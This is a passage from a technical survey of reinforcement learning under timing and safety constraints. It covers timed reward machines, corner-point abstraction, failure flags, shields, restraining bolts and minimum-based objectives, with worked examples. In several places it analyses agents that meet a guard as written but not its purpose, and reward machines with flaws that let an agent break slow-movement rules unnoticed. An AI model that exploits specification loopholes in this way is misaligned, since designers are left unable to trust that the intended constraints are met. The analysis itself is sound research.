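first: [5 − 2 × (1 + 0.9)] − 0.9³ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 1.2 − 0.729 + 5.905 ≈ 6.4

second: [5 − 2 × (1 + 0.9)] + 0 + 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) = 1.2 + 3.937 ≈ 5.1

Waiting all three units in *s*₀ would give about 5.5. The first trajectory is best because it waits where waiting is cheapest.

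Both trajectories enter *s*₃ at time 6, but the reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁵ in one and 0.9⁴ in the other, because the formula discounts a reward only up to the moment the agent chooses its delay and action, before the wait begins. A wait just before a reward doesn't shrink that reward. If the discount ran up to the moment the agent moves, the returns would be about 5.4 and 3.5, and the gap would grow from 1.2 to 1.9. The order of the trajectories is the same under both conventions here, but the choice of convention could change it if the returns were closer.

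### Whole time units and real time

In the real-time version, clocks and delays can take any non-negative value and waiting costs accumulate continuously. The two returns become 6.61 and 5.46. More importantly, the agent gains new options. In another of their examples, it makes two moves, and each has a guard:

- The first move earns 5 if it ends after time 1, and otherwise loses 10.
- The second earns 7 if it ends before time 3, and otherwise loses 10.

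Each unit of time spent waiting carries a penalty of 1. An agent that can wait only in whole units fails one of the two guards. If it doesn't wait, it finishes the first move at exactly time 1, and its return is −10 + 0.9 × 7 = −3.7. If it waits one unit, it finishes the second move at exactly time 3, and its return is about −4.1. An agent that can wait for a fraction of a unit satisfies both guards by waiting 0.1, and its return is about 11.13.

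Shortening the wait further raises the return, which approaches 11.3 as the wait approaches zero. But the first guard fails at zero, and any wait above zero could be shorter, so no policy is optimal. The agent can only learn to get close to 11.3.

With real time, the taxi can also make a move count as slow while barely slowing down. A pause of 0.01 units brings *x* to 1.01, which satisfies *x* > 1, so the move counts as slow and costs about 10.3. Eight such moves take only 8.08 units, so driving slowly no longer conflicts with meeting the deadline. A designer who wants the taxi to wait a full unit would have to write *x* ≥ 2.

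To learn in real time with a table of values, the agent needs a finite set of clock values. One option is to divide each unit of time into equal steps, but with two clocks, using ten times as many steps produces about 100 times as many combinations of clock values. Majumdar and colleagues prefer the corner-point abstraction, which they adapt from research on timed automata with costs.

It starts by grouping clock values into regions. Two settings of the clocks belong to the same region if their whole parts agree and their fractional parts are in the same order. For example, the point *x* = 1.2, *y* = 0.5 lies in a triangular region with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). All points in a region satisfy the same guards. The agent then considers only points very close to a corner. In the taxi task, it can aim to finish a move "just after 1" without choosing between 1.1 and 1.01.

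Corner policies are enough if the return is a linear function of the times at which the agent acts, because a linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner. Discounting makes the function nonlinear, but only slightly when the discount factor is close to 1. The revised paper proves that corner policies come arbitrarily close to any other policy for some discount factor below 1. An earlier version stated a stronger result without that restriction on the discount factor.

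### Reusing each experience

A larger product usually takes longer to explore, but the agent already knows the machine's rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines. After each move from *s* to *s*′, the agent works out the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every possible machine state, and learns from all of these cases. If the robot walks into the office without coffee, ordinary Q-learning records only that the step earned nothing, while the counterfactual method also records that it would have earned 1 with coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra experiences still converges to an optimal policy.

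Majumdar and colleagues extend the method to clocks and delays, much as Harada's and Braun's agents applied one observation to all the times left before a deadline. In the taxi task, a single move could produce 2 × 48 × 2 = 192 experiences, one for each combination of stage, clock values and delay. They limit this number by using only clock values close to the real ones and delays that satisfy some guard. In the experiments, they then keep the 15 experiences with the highest rewards.

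Choosing imagined experiences by reward may introduce a bias when moves have random results. On slippery ice, an experience might rank in the top 15 when the agent happens to slide onto a goal and be left out when it doesn't, so the agent would overestimate its chances of reaching the goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that experiences occur with their true probabilities.

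Reuse across delays also requires that nothing else happens while the agent waits. In the product, the probability of reaching *s*′ is the same for every delay, so the product can't represent traffic clearing or the passenger leaving during the wait. *Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (2025) covers systems such as queues and factories, where events occur at random times, but its machines have no guards on clocks.

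### What the experiments show

Majumdar and colleagues tested tabular Q-learning on the taxi grid and on an 8 × 8 frozen lake with ten holes. On the lake, the agent had to visit three goals in order, and each move succeeded with probability 0.8. They wrote two timed machines for each environment. Every result is an average over ten runs of up to 300,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.999. The paper plots learning curves of the returns but doesn't list final scores.

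In the first comparison, learning with extra experiences that used counterfactual clock values and delays led to clearly higher returns and shorter episodes than learning without them. This held in both environments, with whole-unit and with real-time clocks.

The second compared the corner-point abstraction with whole-unit clocks, equal steps of 0.2 and 0.5, and an ordinary reward machine. The corner-point agents consistently had the highest returns. Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to choose delays that only just satisfy a guard such as *y* > 1. This is the same loophole as in the taxi example, so part of the advantage comes from satisfying the slow-driving rule as written but not its purpose.

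The agents with an ordinary reward machine finished their episodes fastest but broke several timing constraints. They also could not choose to wait, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of clocks from the benefit of being able to wait. An agent that could choose delays but whose reward machine had no clocks would have been a useful extra baseline.

In a third test, the taxi had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15 and deliver her within 15 more. An agent that earned only a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence did not reliably learn it, but an agent that also earned rewards for each completed stage did. Both agents had the same clocks and guards, so this result measures the effect of the intermediate rewards.

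Rewarding intermediate stages can change which policy is optimal. Suppose each of three stages is worth 1. A policy that always completes two stages but never the third earns 2, while a policy that completes all three with probability 0.6 and otherwise none earns 1.8 on average. The first policy has the higher return even though it never finishes the task. This problem doesn't arise in the taxi task, because one policy can complete every stage with certainty. For other tasks, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a safer way to add intermediate rewards. Their method assigns a number Φ to each machine state and adds γΦ(*u*′) − Φ(*u*) to the reward for moving from *u* to *u*′, which leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

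### Larger products, unreliable events and machines that are hard to write

The product grows quickly with the number of clocks, especially in real time:

| Task | Clocks | Whole-unit product | States visited | Real-time product | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | 1 | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, second machine | 2 | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
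| Frozen lake, first machine | 2 | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen lake, second machine | 1 | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

The whole-unit sizes follow from merging. The second taxi machine has five states, one clock with 17 values and another with three, so its product with the 500-state taxi environment has 500 × 5 × 17 × 3 = 127,500 states. If the clocks did not have separate limits, both would need 17 values and the product would have 722,500 states.

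The agents visited only a small part of each product, because most of its states were unreachable from the start. Learning took between 35 seconds and six minutes, so size was not a serious obstacle in these experiments. However, all four tasks were small enough for tabular learning, and the paper leaves continuous control with neural networks to future work.

Reward machines also depend on correct event labels. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the agent can always tell whether each event is true. If a sensor misses the pickup, the machine stays in the first stage and the delivery earns nothing. A correct label that arrives two time units late turns a pickup at time 13 into a missed deadline. Researchers have begun to work on unreliable labels, for instance in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024). Events can also only be true or false, so using a quantity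 such as the distance to a goal requires an extension like the one Levina, Pappas and colleagues propose in *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024).

Someone has to write these machines, and small mistakes are easy to overlook. In the second taxi machine of Majumdar and colleagues, the rules for the first two legs reset the slow-driving clock after every move, but the rules for the drive to the destination don't, so only the first move on that leg can count as too fast. In their second machine for the frozen lake, the slow-movement rule for the middle goal has the guard *x* > 0, which is always true because every action takes at least one unit of time. Neither machine fully enforces slow movement, so an agent could break that requirement and still earn a high return without anyone noticing.

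Software that translates a logical formula into an automaton avoids some of this work. For LTL, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, though Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that existing tools work well in practice.

Timed logics make deadlines easier to write. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use metric interval temporal logic, which attaches a time window to each operator, in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*. The taxi's deadline becomes F *pickup* with the window [0, 14]. Their method translates such formulas into timed automata and forms the product with the environment. The agent earns a positive reward only when it meets all the time constraints, and it learned to meet them in two grid worlds and a simulated office. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a similar approach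 to a logic for continuous signals.

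## Keeping a condition true for a whole episode

The state has to record the time for a reward to express a deadline. A maintenance constraint needs less memory, because the state only has to record whether the condition has already failed. The simplest reward needs no memory and subtracts a penalty for every step on which the condition fails.

### Counting violating steps

Suppose the cleaning robot is not waterproof, so one step in the water ruins it and further steps do no extra harm. Compare two policies:

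| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Violating steps in each of those | Expected violating steps | Episodes that keep the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| B | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

With a penalty of *c* per violating step and no discounting, A's expected return is −*c* and B's is −0.5*c*. B therefore ranks above A for every positive *c*, even though B ruins the robot five times as often.

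The designer could instead penalise only the step on which the robot enters the water. This gives the right order if A's ten violating steps are consecutive, but not if the robot enters and leaves the water ten times.

The expected number of violating steps is an upper bound on the probability of violation, because every episode that breaks the condition contains at least one such step. An average of 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes fail. But the bound can be far too high. A's average of 1, for example, gives a bound of 100%, which doesn't rule out any probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a suitable limit on accumulated cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two are not equivalent.

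An average can also hide very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of ten others. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25. They trained standard safe-learning algorithms with that budget on three simulated navigation tasks, where cost is the number of violations in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

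### A product of yes-or-no values

Let *h*ₜ be 1 if the condition holds at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The condition holds throughout an episode of *T* steps if

*h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*_T = 1.

Suppose each step scores 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it is violated. One violation makes the product of the scores zero, and further violations don't change it, whereas each violation lowers the sum by the same amount. To match the product, a summed reward would have to lose its entire value at the first violation and nothing at later ones. A Markov reward on the original states can't do this because it doesn't depend on whether a violation has already occurred.

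Logarithms turn products into sums, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Any policy with any risk of violation would therefore get an expected return of minus infinity, which would make policies A and B equally bad.

### A flag for the first failure

The repair is to add a flag to the state. It starts at 0, changes to 1 at the first violation and stays there. The agent gets a penalty of 1 when the flag changes and no penalty otherwise. The total penalty is then 1 in an episode that breaks the condition and 0 in any other, so without discounting

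expected penalty = 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation) = P(violation).

Policy A now has an expected penalty of 0.1 and B has 0.5, so A correctly ranks above B. The flag at most doubles the number of states, from 6 to 12 on the robot's floor. The flag is also a reward machine with two states.

If the episode ends at the first violation, the designer doesn't need the flag. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use terminal "error states" of this kind, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They prove that if entering an error state incurs a single undiscounted cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of ending in an error state.

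Discounting breaks this equality. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 lowers the return by only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. A policy that always fails at step 200 therefore has a higher expected return than one that fails at the start of 20% of episodes and never fails in the rest.

If a flag records the failure and the episode continues, an agent that has already failed has no further penalty to avoid, so it may drive through the water for the rest of the episode. Making failure a terminal state prevents this, but the agent can then avoid later step costs by failing early. If each step costs 1 and the dock is 30 steps away, a robot next to the water gets a higher return by driving in at once, unless the penalty is at least 29.

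### The price of a violation

Most agents also have a task. If the penalty for the first violation is *p*, the agent maximises

expected task reward − *p* × P(violation).

Suppose a safe route earns 10, while a shortcut earns 14 but breaks the condition with probability 0.1:

| Penalty *p* | Safe route | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 14 − 2 = 12 | Shortcut |
| 40 | 10 | 14 − 4 = 10 | Tie |
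| 100 | 10 | 14 − 10 = 4 | Safe route |

A penalty of 100 lowers the shortcut's expected return by 1 for each percentage point of risk. That looks sufficient at the original 10% risk, but if the risk were 1%, the expected return would be 13 and the agent would take the shortcut. The agent would also accept a 10% risk for a shortcut that earned more than 20. Whatever the penalty, the agent will take the risk if the gain is large enough or the risk is small enough.

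Accepting a small risk for a large gain can be reasonable, and a designer who knows how much gain justifies a given risk can set the penalty accordingly. However, Geibel and Wysotzki point out that a designer who uses a large negative reward doesn't know how much risk the resulting policy takes. They also consider it inappropriate to add a penalty for an explosion to the plant's yield when human lives are at stake.

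In a particular environment, a finite penalty may still be enough to rule out every violation. If no policy can gain more than 4 by taking risks, and every risky policy fails at least 1% of the time, any penalty above 4/0.01 = 400 is enough. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a sufficient finite penalty exists for deterministic environments if there is a limit on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. With that penalty or any larger one, every optimal policy is safe and is the best of the safe policies.

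The required penalty can be hard to predict. The bound on it contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where *T* is the longest possible time between the point of no return and the failure itself. With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 3 for 10 steps and 194 for 50 steps. It grows with *T* because discounting shrinks the penalty's effect on the earlier decision that caused the failure.

The task reward matters too. In one of their examples, a satellite must not crash or drift out of radio range:

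- With a reward of 1 for being at rest at the right distance, any positive penalty is enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty has to be 111. A satellite can earn this reward while moving too fast to recover.
- With penalties for high speed and for using the thruster, it has to be at least 136, since staying safe now has a cost.

Massiani and colleagues warn that an enormous penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, although these results suggest it is the safe choice and in theory it does no harm. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes. With *p* = 100, the penalty adds a standard deviation of about 3 to the return. With *p* = 10,000, it adds about 316, enough to hide a difference of 4 in task reward. The agent would then need roughly 100,000 episodes to reduce the standard error of its average return to 1.

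Heavy penalties can also train an agent to stop pursuing the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on a navigation task with many hazards. As the methods penalised cost more strongly, the task return approached zero, yet the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, well over the budget of 25. On two simulated running tasks, several methods kept this cost within the budget and maintained the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards in the navigation task may lie where the agent needs to go, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

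### The set of safe states

A designer can remove the actions that lead to violations instead of penalizing the violations. This requires finding the states from which the agent can keep the condition true whatever happens.

For example, a robot might move along a row of six cells in which cell 6 is under water. It can move forward or back by one cell, except that moving back in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Cells 4 and 5 slope towards the water. On these two cells, moving forward always works, but trying to move back fails with probability 0.1, and the robot then slides one cell forward.

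Start with all the dry cells. Remove every cell in which each available action could take the robot out of the set, and repeat until nothing changes:

| Round | Set at the start | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | Either move may end in the water |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Either move may end in cell 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | None | Moving back keeps the robot in the set |

The safe set is {1, 2, 3}. Cells 4 and 5 are dry, but once the robot enters either one, it can no longer be sure of staying dry. A rule that forbids only moves into the water would come too late, because in cell 5 even moving back may fail.

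For deterministic environments, Massiani and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel. They note that if the agent must never fail, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP inside this set. The task reward can then be Markov, and the state needs no failure flag because the flag would never change.

### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks the agent's unsafe actions. In the example, the only action it forbids within the safe set is moving forward from cell 3. The robot can try anything else, even during training, without risk of getting wet.

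*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that can handle such lists. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It works with any algorithm but can bias learning, because the agent may see the result of an action it did not choose.

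Both need a model of the environment, though only of the parts that affect safety. To find the safe set above, we needed to know which outcomes were possible, but not how likely they were or what the task reward was.

The drawback is that such a shield blocks any action that could eventually lead to a violation, however unlikely. Suppose the robot has to fetch something from cell 4. If it always tries to move back, its risks *r*₄ and *r*₅ of ever getting wet from cells 4 and 5 are

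*r*₄ = 0.1*r*₅ and *r*₅ = 0.1 + 0.9*r*₄,

which gives *r*₄ ≈ 0.011 and *r*₅ ≈ 0.11. One trip has a risk of only 1.1%, but the shield makes the task impossible.

Pranger and Könighofer therefore let the designer set a threshold. For each action, their software calculates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is below the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.02 permits the trip to cell 4 every time, and after 50 trips the robot has got wet with probability 1 − 0.989⁵⁰ ≈ 42%. So a threshold on single actions does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some policies that already respect it.

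Shields with a threshold also need the model's probabilities and accurate calculations. Applying the two equations repeatedly, starting from zero, approaches the true risks from below, so if the calculation stops early, the calculated risks are too low. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead uses algorithms that give an upper bound on the risk. It also adds the remaining permitted risk to the state, so that the shield can limit the risk over a whole episode.

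### How shields perform

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent slipped with probability 0.1, earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

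Exploration causes some of those falls, but the penalty of 1 is also small enough to make some risks worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a route that saves five steps is worth taking if the chance of falling into the lava is below about 2.5%.

In the second environment, an opponent patrols the grid and can catch the agent. The shield was designed for the opponent's worst possible moves, with a threshold of zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without a shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the number of captures kept rising.

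Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method in environments with 81 to about 100,000 states and with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. It also clearly outperformed CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard algorithms that try to keep average cost below a threshold. The safety constraint slowed learning most in a task where the agent had to cross a bridge over lava, because the direct path was too risky and the agent had to find another. In the largest environment, a version of Pac-Man, the safety model left out the coins, which affect only the reward.

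If the designer has no model, the agent can learn one, but it then needs other knowledge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines learned dynamics with a backup controller that takes over when the agent might leave a region already verified as safe. When balancing a pole on a cart, the shielded agent achieved the full return of 200 and was always safe. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 188 and was safe 91% of the time, but CPO matched the shielded agent on both measures, so this task doesn't show that a shield is necessary. A simulated hopping robot also stayed safe, but only because the shield intervened at every step, leaving the backup controller in charge throughout.

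### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) propose the restraining bolt for designers who have no model of the environment and cannot change how the agent perceives it. A restraining bolt is an external monitor with its own sensors. It checks the agent's behavior against a rule written in a version of LTL for finite trajectories, and gives the agent an extra reward for obeying the rule. As with a reward machine, the agent also sees which state the rule's automaton is in.

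One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can see where people are but doesn't know who they are, how old they are or what they have already received. The bolt has this information, and its rule is that the robot must serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the best policy for the combined rewards using only its own observations and the automaton's state. They assume that the bolt's other information doesn't help predict what happens next. This assumption may fail at the party if guests change places, because the robot can't tell where the minors are now.

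The bolt needs no model of how the environment behaves. It needs sensors that detect violations, and its designer has to know the rough size of the agent's task rewards in order to scale the extra reward. That scaling matters because a bolt does not forbid anything. Suppose it pays *r* at the end of every episode in which the robot stays dry. Without discounting, the expected payment is

*r* × (1 − P(violation)) = *r* − *r* × P(violation).

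The first term is the same for all policies, so the bolt has the same effect as a failure flag with a penalty of *r*. An agent will still break the rule if doing so earns enough task reward, which is why De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that it will conform "as much as possible".

The separation does make a rule easy to reuse. In the video game Breakout, De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two agents, requiring them to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, and it learned to follow the rule after an hour of training. The other could also shoot at the bricks, and it learned after five minutes on a slightly different layout. The researchers chose training times long enough for the agent to find a policy that obeyed the rule, so the times do not measure reliability.

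Later work has focused on the size of the extra reward. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaced rewards for obeying social and legal norms with penalties for breaking them, but designers still had to find the right penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), by the same researchers, treats each norm as a separate objective, so that an algorithm can choose the weights and give some norms priority over others. It also provides formal guarantees on minimising violations. Even a policy that minimises violations may commit some, and an agent that learns from penalties may have to break a norm during training to discover it.

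## Keeping a quantity above a level at every moment

A failure flag records the same violation whether a robot's battery dips just below the required charge or runs flat. If the size of the shortfall matters, a designer can instead have the agent maximize the lowest value the quantity reaches during an episode. The quantity might be a battery's charge, the distance from an obstacle or the bandwidth of each link on a network route.

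### A sure level or a gamble

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first level is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state and chooses between a guaranteed level of 2 and a gamble that gives 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 4 with probability 0.7. The score is the lower of the two levels.

| First level | Expected minimum with the sure level | Expected minimum with the gamble | Better choice |
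|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85 | Sure level |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.25 | Gamble |

After a 1, the gamble can't raise the minimum and may lower it. After a 3, the sure level always lowers the minimum to 2, while the gamble usually keeps it at 3. An agent that remembers the first level can therefore take the sure level after a 1 and the gamble after a 3, which gives an average minimum of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.625.

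Always taking the sure level averages 1.5, always gambling averages 1.55, and randomising between them gives an average in between. A stationary policy on the original states therefore averages at most 1.55, so a Markov reward on those states fails here for the same reason as with a deadline. Maximising the plain sum of levels means gambling after either first level, because the gamble's mean of 2.95 is higher than the sure level.

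A high expected minimum is also a different goal from staying above a fixed level. If the level must never drop below 1, always taking the sure level meets the requirement in every episode, while the policy that averages 1.625 violates it in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of episodes. A designer with a firm threshold is therefore better off using the failure flag.

### Remembering the lowest level so far

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, add the missing memory to the state and pay the agent each change in the objective. For a minimum, the memory is a single number *h*, the lowest level so far. The first reward is the first level, and every later reward is

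min(0, new level − *h*).

In the example, after a 1, the sure level earns 0 and the gamble earns 0.3 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.15 on average. After a 3, the sure level earns −1 and the gamble earns 0.3 × (0.5 − 3) = −0.75 on average. An ordinary learning algorithm now makes the right choice in both cases.

The rewards in an episode add up to the final minimum. If the level is 3 and then 0.5, for example, the rewards are 3 and −2.5, which sum to 0.5. Bowling and colleagues' reward for arbitrary utilities uses the same cancellation but needs the full history, while this one needs only *h*. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected return equals the expected objective for every policy, so the reward ranks all policies correctly as well as preserving the optimum.

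Their method covers any function of the rewards in an episode, though the memory it needs may grow with the episode's length. A fixed amount of memory is enough if the function combines a fixed number of running quantities, such as a minimum, a sum or a product. For example, the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average gains with their variability, needs only a count, a running mean and a running mean of squares.

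With discounting, the terms no longer cancel. If γ = 0.99, a level that falls from 10 to 2 at step 50 gives a return of 10 − 8 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 5.2. A level that stays at 5 throughout gives a lower return, 5, even though its minimum is higher.

Earlier methods did not use the extra memory. According to Nägele and colleagues, Quah and Quek adapted Q-learning to a maximum in 2006, and Cui and Yu showed in 2023 that this approach is guaranteed to find the best policy only in deterministic environments. Nägele and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step problem much like the one above. The first level is 1 or −1, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. With memory, the best expected minimum is −0.15. Nägele and colleagues report −0.5 for Cui and Yu's method, which always takes the sure 0.

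That comparison makes the older method look worse than it should. The reported values match a calculation that sets the value after the last step to 0, which leaves out the gamble's possible gain. Without this cap, the older method would always gamble and average −0.2, only slightly worse than −0.15.

Nägele and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in random wind, penalizing the highest speed during the flight. Across a range of penalty sizes, these agents achieved a better trade-off between top speed and the ordinary landing reward than agents penalized for squared speed at every step. The comparison covers only one summed penalty, and a penalty on speed above some threshold might have come closer to the results of the top-speed penalty.

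The reward is zero unless the agent reaches a new low, so useful feedback can be rare. Nägele and colleagues studied related tasks in which the score was the best solution found during an episode. They saw slow early learning once episodes ran to many hundreds of steps.

### Changing the recursion and leaving the state alone

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the original states and rewards and change the Bellman equation. For an undiscounted minimum, it becomes

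V(s) = min(r, V(s′)),

with a value of infinity once the episode is over. Other objectives need more than one number. To compute a mean, for example, the recursion passes back a count and a sum and divides them at the end.

In a deterministic environment, the agent can follow the right policy without any memory by choosing the action with the highest future minimum. This works because a higher minimum over the remaining steps can never lower the minimum of the whole episode, whatever the lowest level so far.

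This argument fails when outcomes are random, because the expected minimum generally differs from the minimum of the expected levels. Tang and colleagues note this, consider both objectives useful, and leave a full study of the random case to future work.

In the example, a recursion that passes back averages selects the gamble after either first level, because the gamble averages 2.95 and the sure level is 2. The first level averages 2, so the value at the start is min(2, 2.95) = 2, although the agent's expected minimum is only 1.55. Always taking the sure level has the same minimum of expected levels, min(2, 2) = 2, so this objective doesn't distinguish the two policies. A learner that updates from individual observed levels would estimate the value at the start as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.95 = 1.975, which is also too high.

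Tang and colleagues suggest optimising the expected minimum by learning the whole distribution of future minimums. This gives the correct value of 1.55 for always gambling, but it can't raise the agent's score to 1.625, because the state still doesn't record the first level.

An agent that ranks actions by their expected future minimum can choose badly even when it needs no memory. If the first level were always 1, a stationary policy could make the best choice by always taking the sure level. This agent would still gamble, because it ignores that later levels above 1 can't raise the overall minimum.

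Loops cause a further difficulty. Suppose a robot can stay forever in a state where the level is 5. Its value must satisfy V = min(5, V), which is true of every number up to 5, so the equation doesn't determine the value. Tang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for update rules that shrink differences, as discounting does. But the discounted equation here is V = min(5, 0.9V), and its only solution is 0, even though the robot keeps the level at 5. Any other positive level would also give 0.

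In their experiments, different aggregations produced visibly different behaviour. On a continuous version of the spacecraft task, an agent that maximised its lowest reward descended cautiously. An agent that maximised the sum of its rewards minus their variance stayed in the air, because both landing and crashing bring extreme rewards.

They also compared their method with that of Nägele and colleagues on a stock portfolio, using the Sharpe ratio. In the test period, the new recursion averaged 1.12 and the extra memory 0.48, but the standard deviations over five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, so the gap is little more than one standard error. Nägele and colleagues had found that optimising the exact ratio instead of a standard approximation improved the score in the training years (13.33 against 10.51) but not in the test years (0.51 against 0.53). Overfitting to past prices probably matters more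 on this task than the choice between the two methods.

### Remembering a running total

For some goals, the useful thing to remember is a total. Suppose a battery should end an episode with a charge as close to 10 as possible. One step before the end, the charge is 8 in some episodes and 12 in others, and the agent can add 2 or draw 2. If the state doesn't include the charge, the agent has to act the same way in both cases.

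Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add such a total to the state under the name of stock, an idea they credit to Bäuerle and Ott's work of 2011. After a reward *r*, the stock *c* becomes

*c*′ = (*c* + *r*)/γ.

Without discounting, the stock is a running total, and the designer can choose its starting value. If an empty battery starts with a stock of −10, a charge of 8 corresponds to a stock of −2 and a charge of 12 to +2. The agent's task is then to bring the stock to zero.

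With discounting, dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. For γ = 0.9, a stock of −10 and a reward of 2 give a new stock of (−10 + 2)/0.9 ≈ −8.9. The agent still needs a return of 8 measured from the start, which is 8.9 measured from the next step.

The rescaling limits which goals the method can handle. Dividing every number by 0.9 doesn't change the goal of getting as close to zero as possible, but it does change the goal of ending between −1 and 1, because after one step that range becomes about −1.1 to 1.1. To keep the range fixed, a designer would have to avoid discounting or add a clock.

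If a battery's charge must stay within a range at every step, the designer can start the undiscounted stock at the battery's initial charge, so that the stock always equals the current charge. The designer can then end the episode as soon as the stock leaves the range. Ávila Pires and colleagues explicitly allow this kind of rule.

They use stock for several other goals, including keeping a group of quantities near their targets and improving the average of the worst outcomes. In the video game Pong, they show that one trained agent can reach various specific scores, depending on its starting stock.

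However, a total can't replace a running minimum. Levels of 3 and 3 have the same total as levels of 1 and 5, but different minimums. If the agent then had to choose between the sure level and the gamble, it should gamble after 3 and 3 but take the sure level after 1 and 5.

### Margins over time windows

Many tasks require both keeping a quantity above a level at every moment and meeting a deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for specifying such tasks. Its basic statements compare a number with zero, as in *charge* − 2 ≥ 0, and its operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") apply over time windows, as in the taxi's deadline.

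Each formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score measures the margin. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the standard rules:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| *μ* ≥ 0 | the value of *μ* |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
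| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| G φ over a window | the smallest value of φ in the window |
| F φ over a window | the largest value of φ in the window |

Suppose a robot must come within 1 metre of its dock by step 4 and keep its charge at 2 or more until then:

F (1 − *distance* ≥ 0) and G (*charge* − 2 ≥ 0), both with the window [0, 4].

In one episode the margins are:

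| Step | 1 − distance | Charge − 2 | Score if the episode ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |

The deadline part scores 0.8, the largest value in its column, and the maintenance part scores 0.3, the smallest in its column. The robustness is the smaller of the two scores, 0.3, so the charge limited it.

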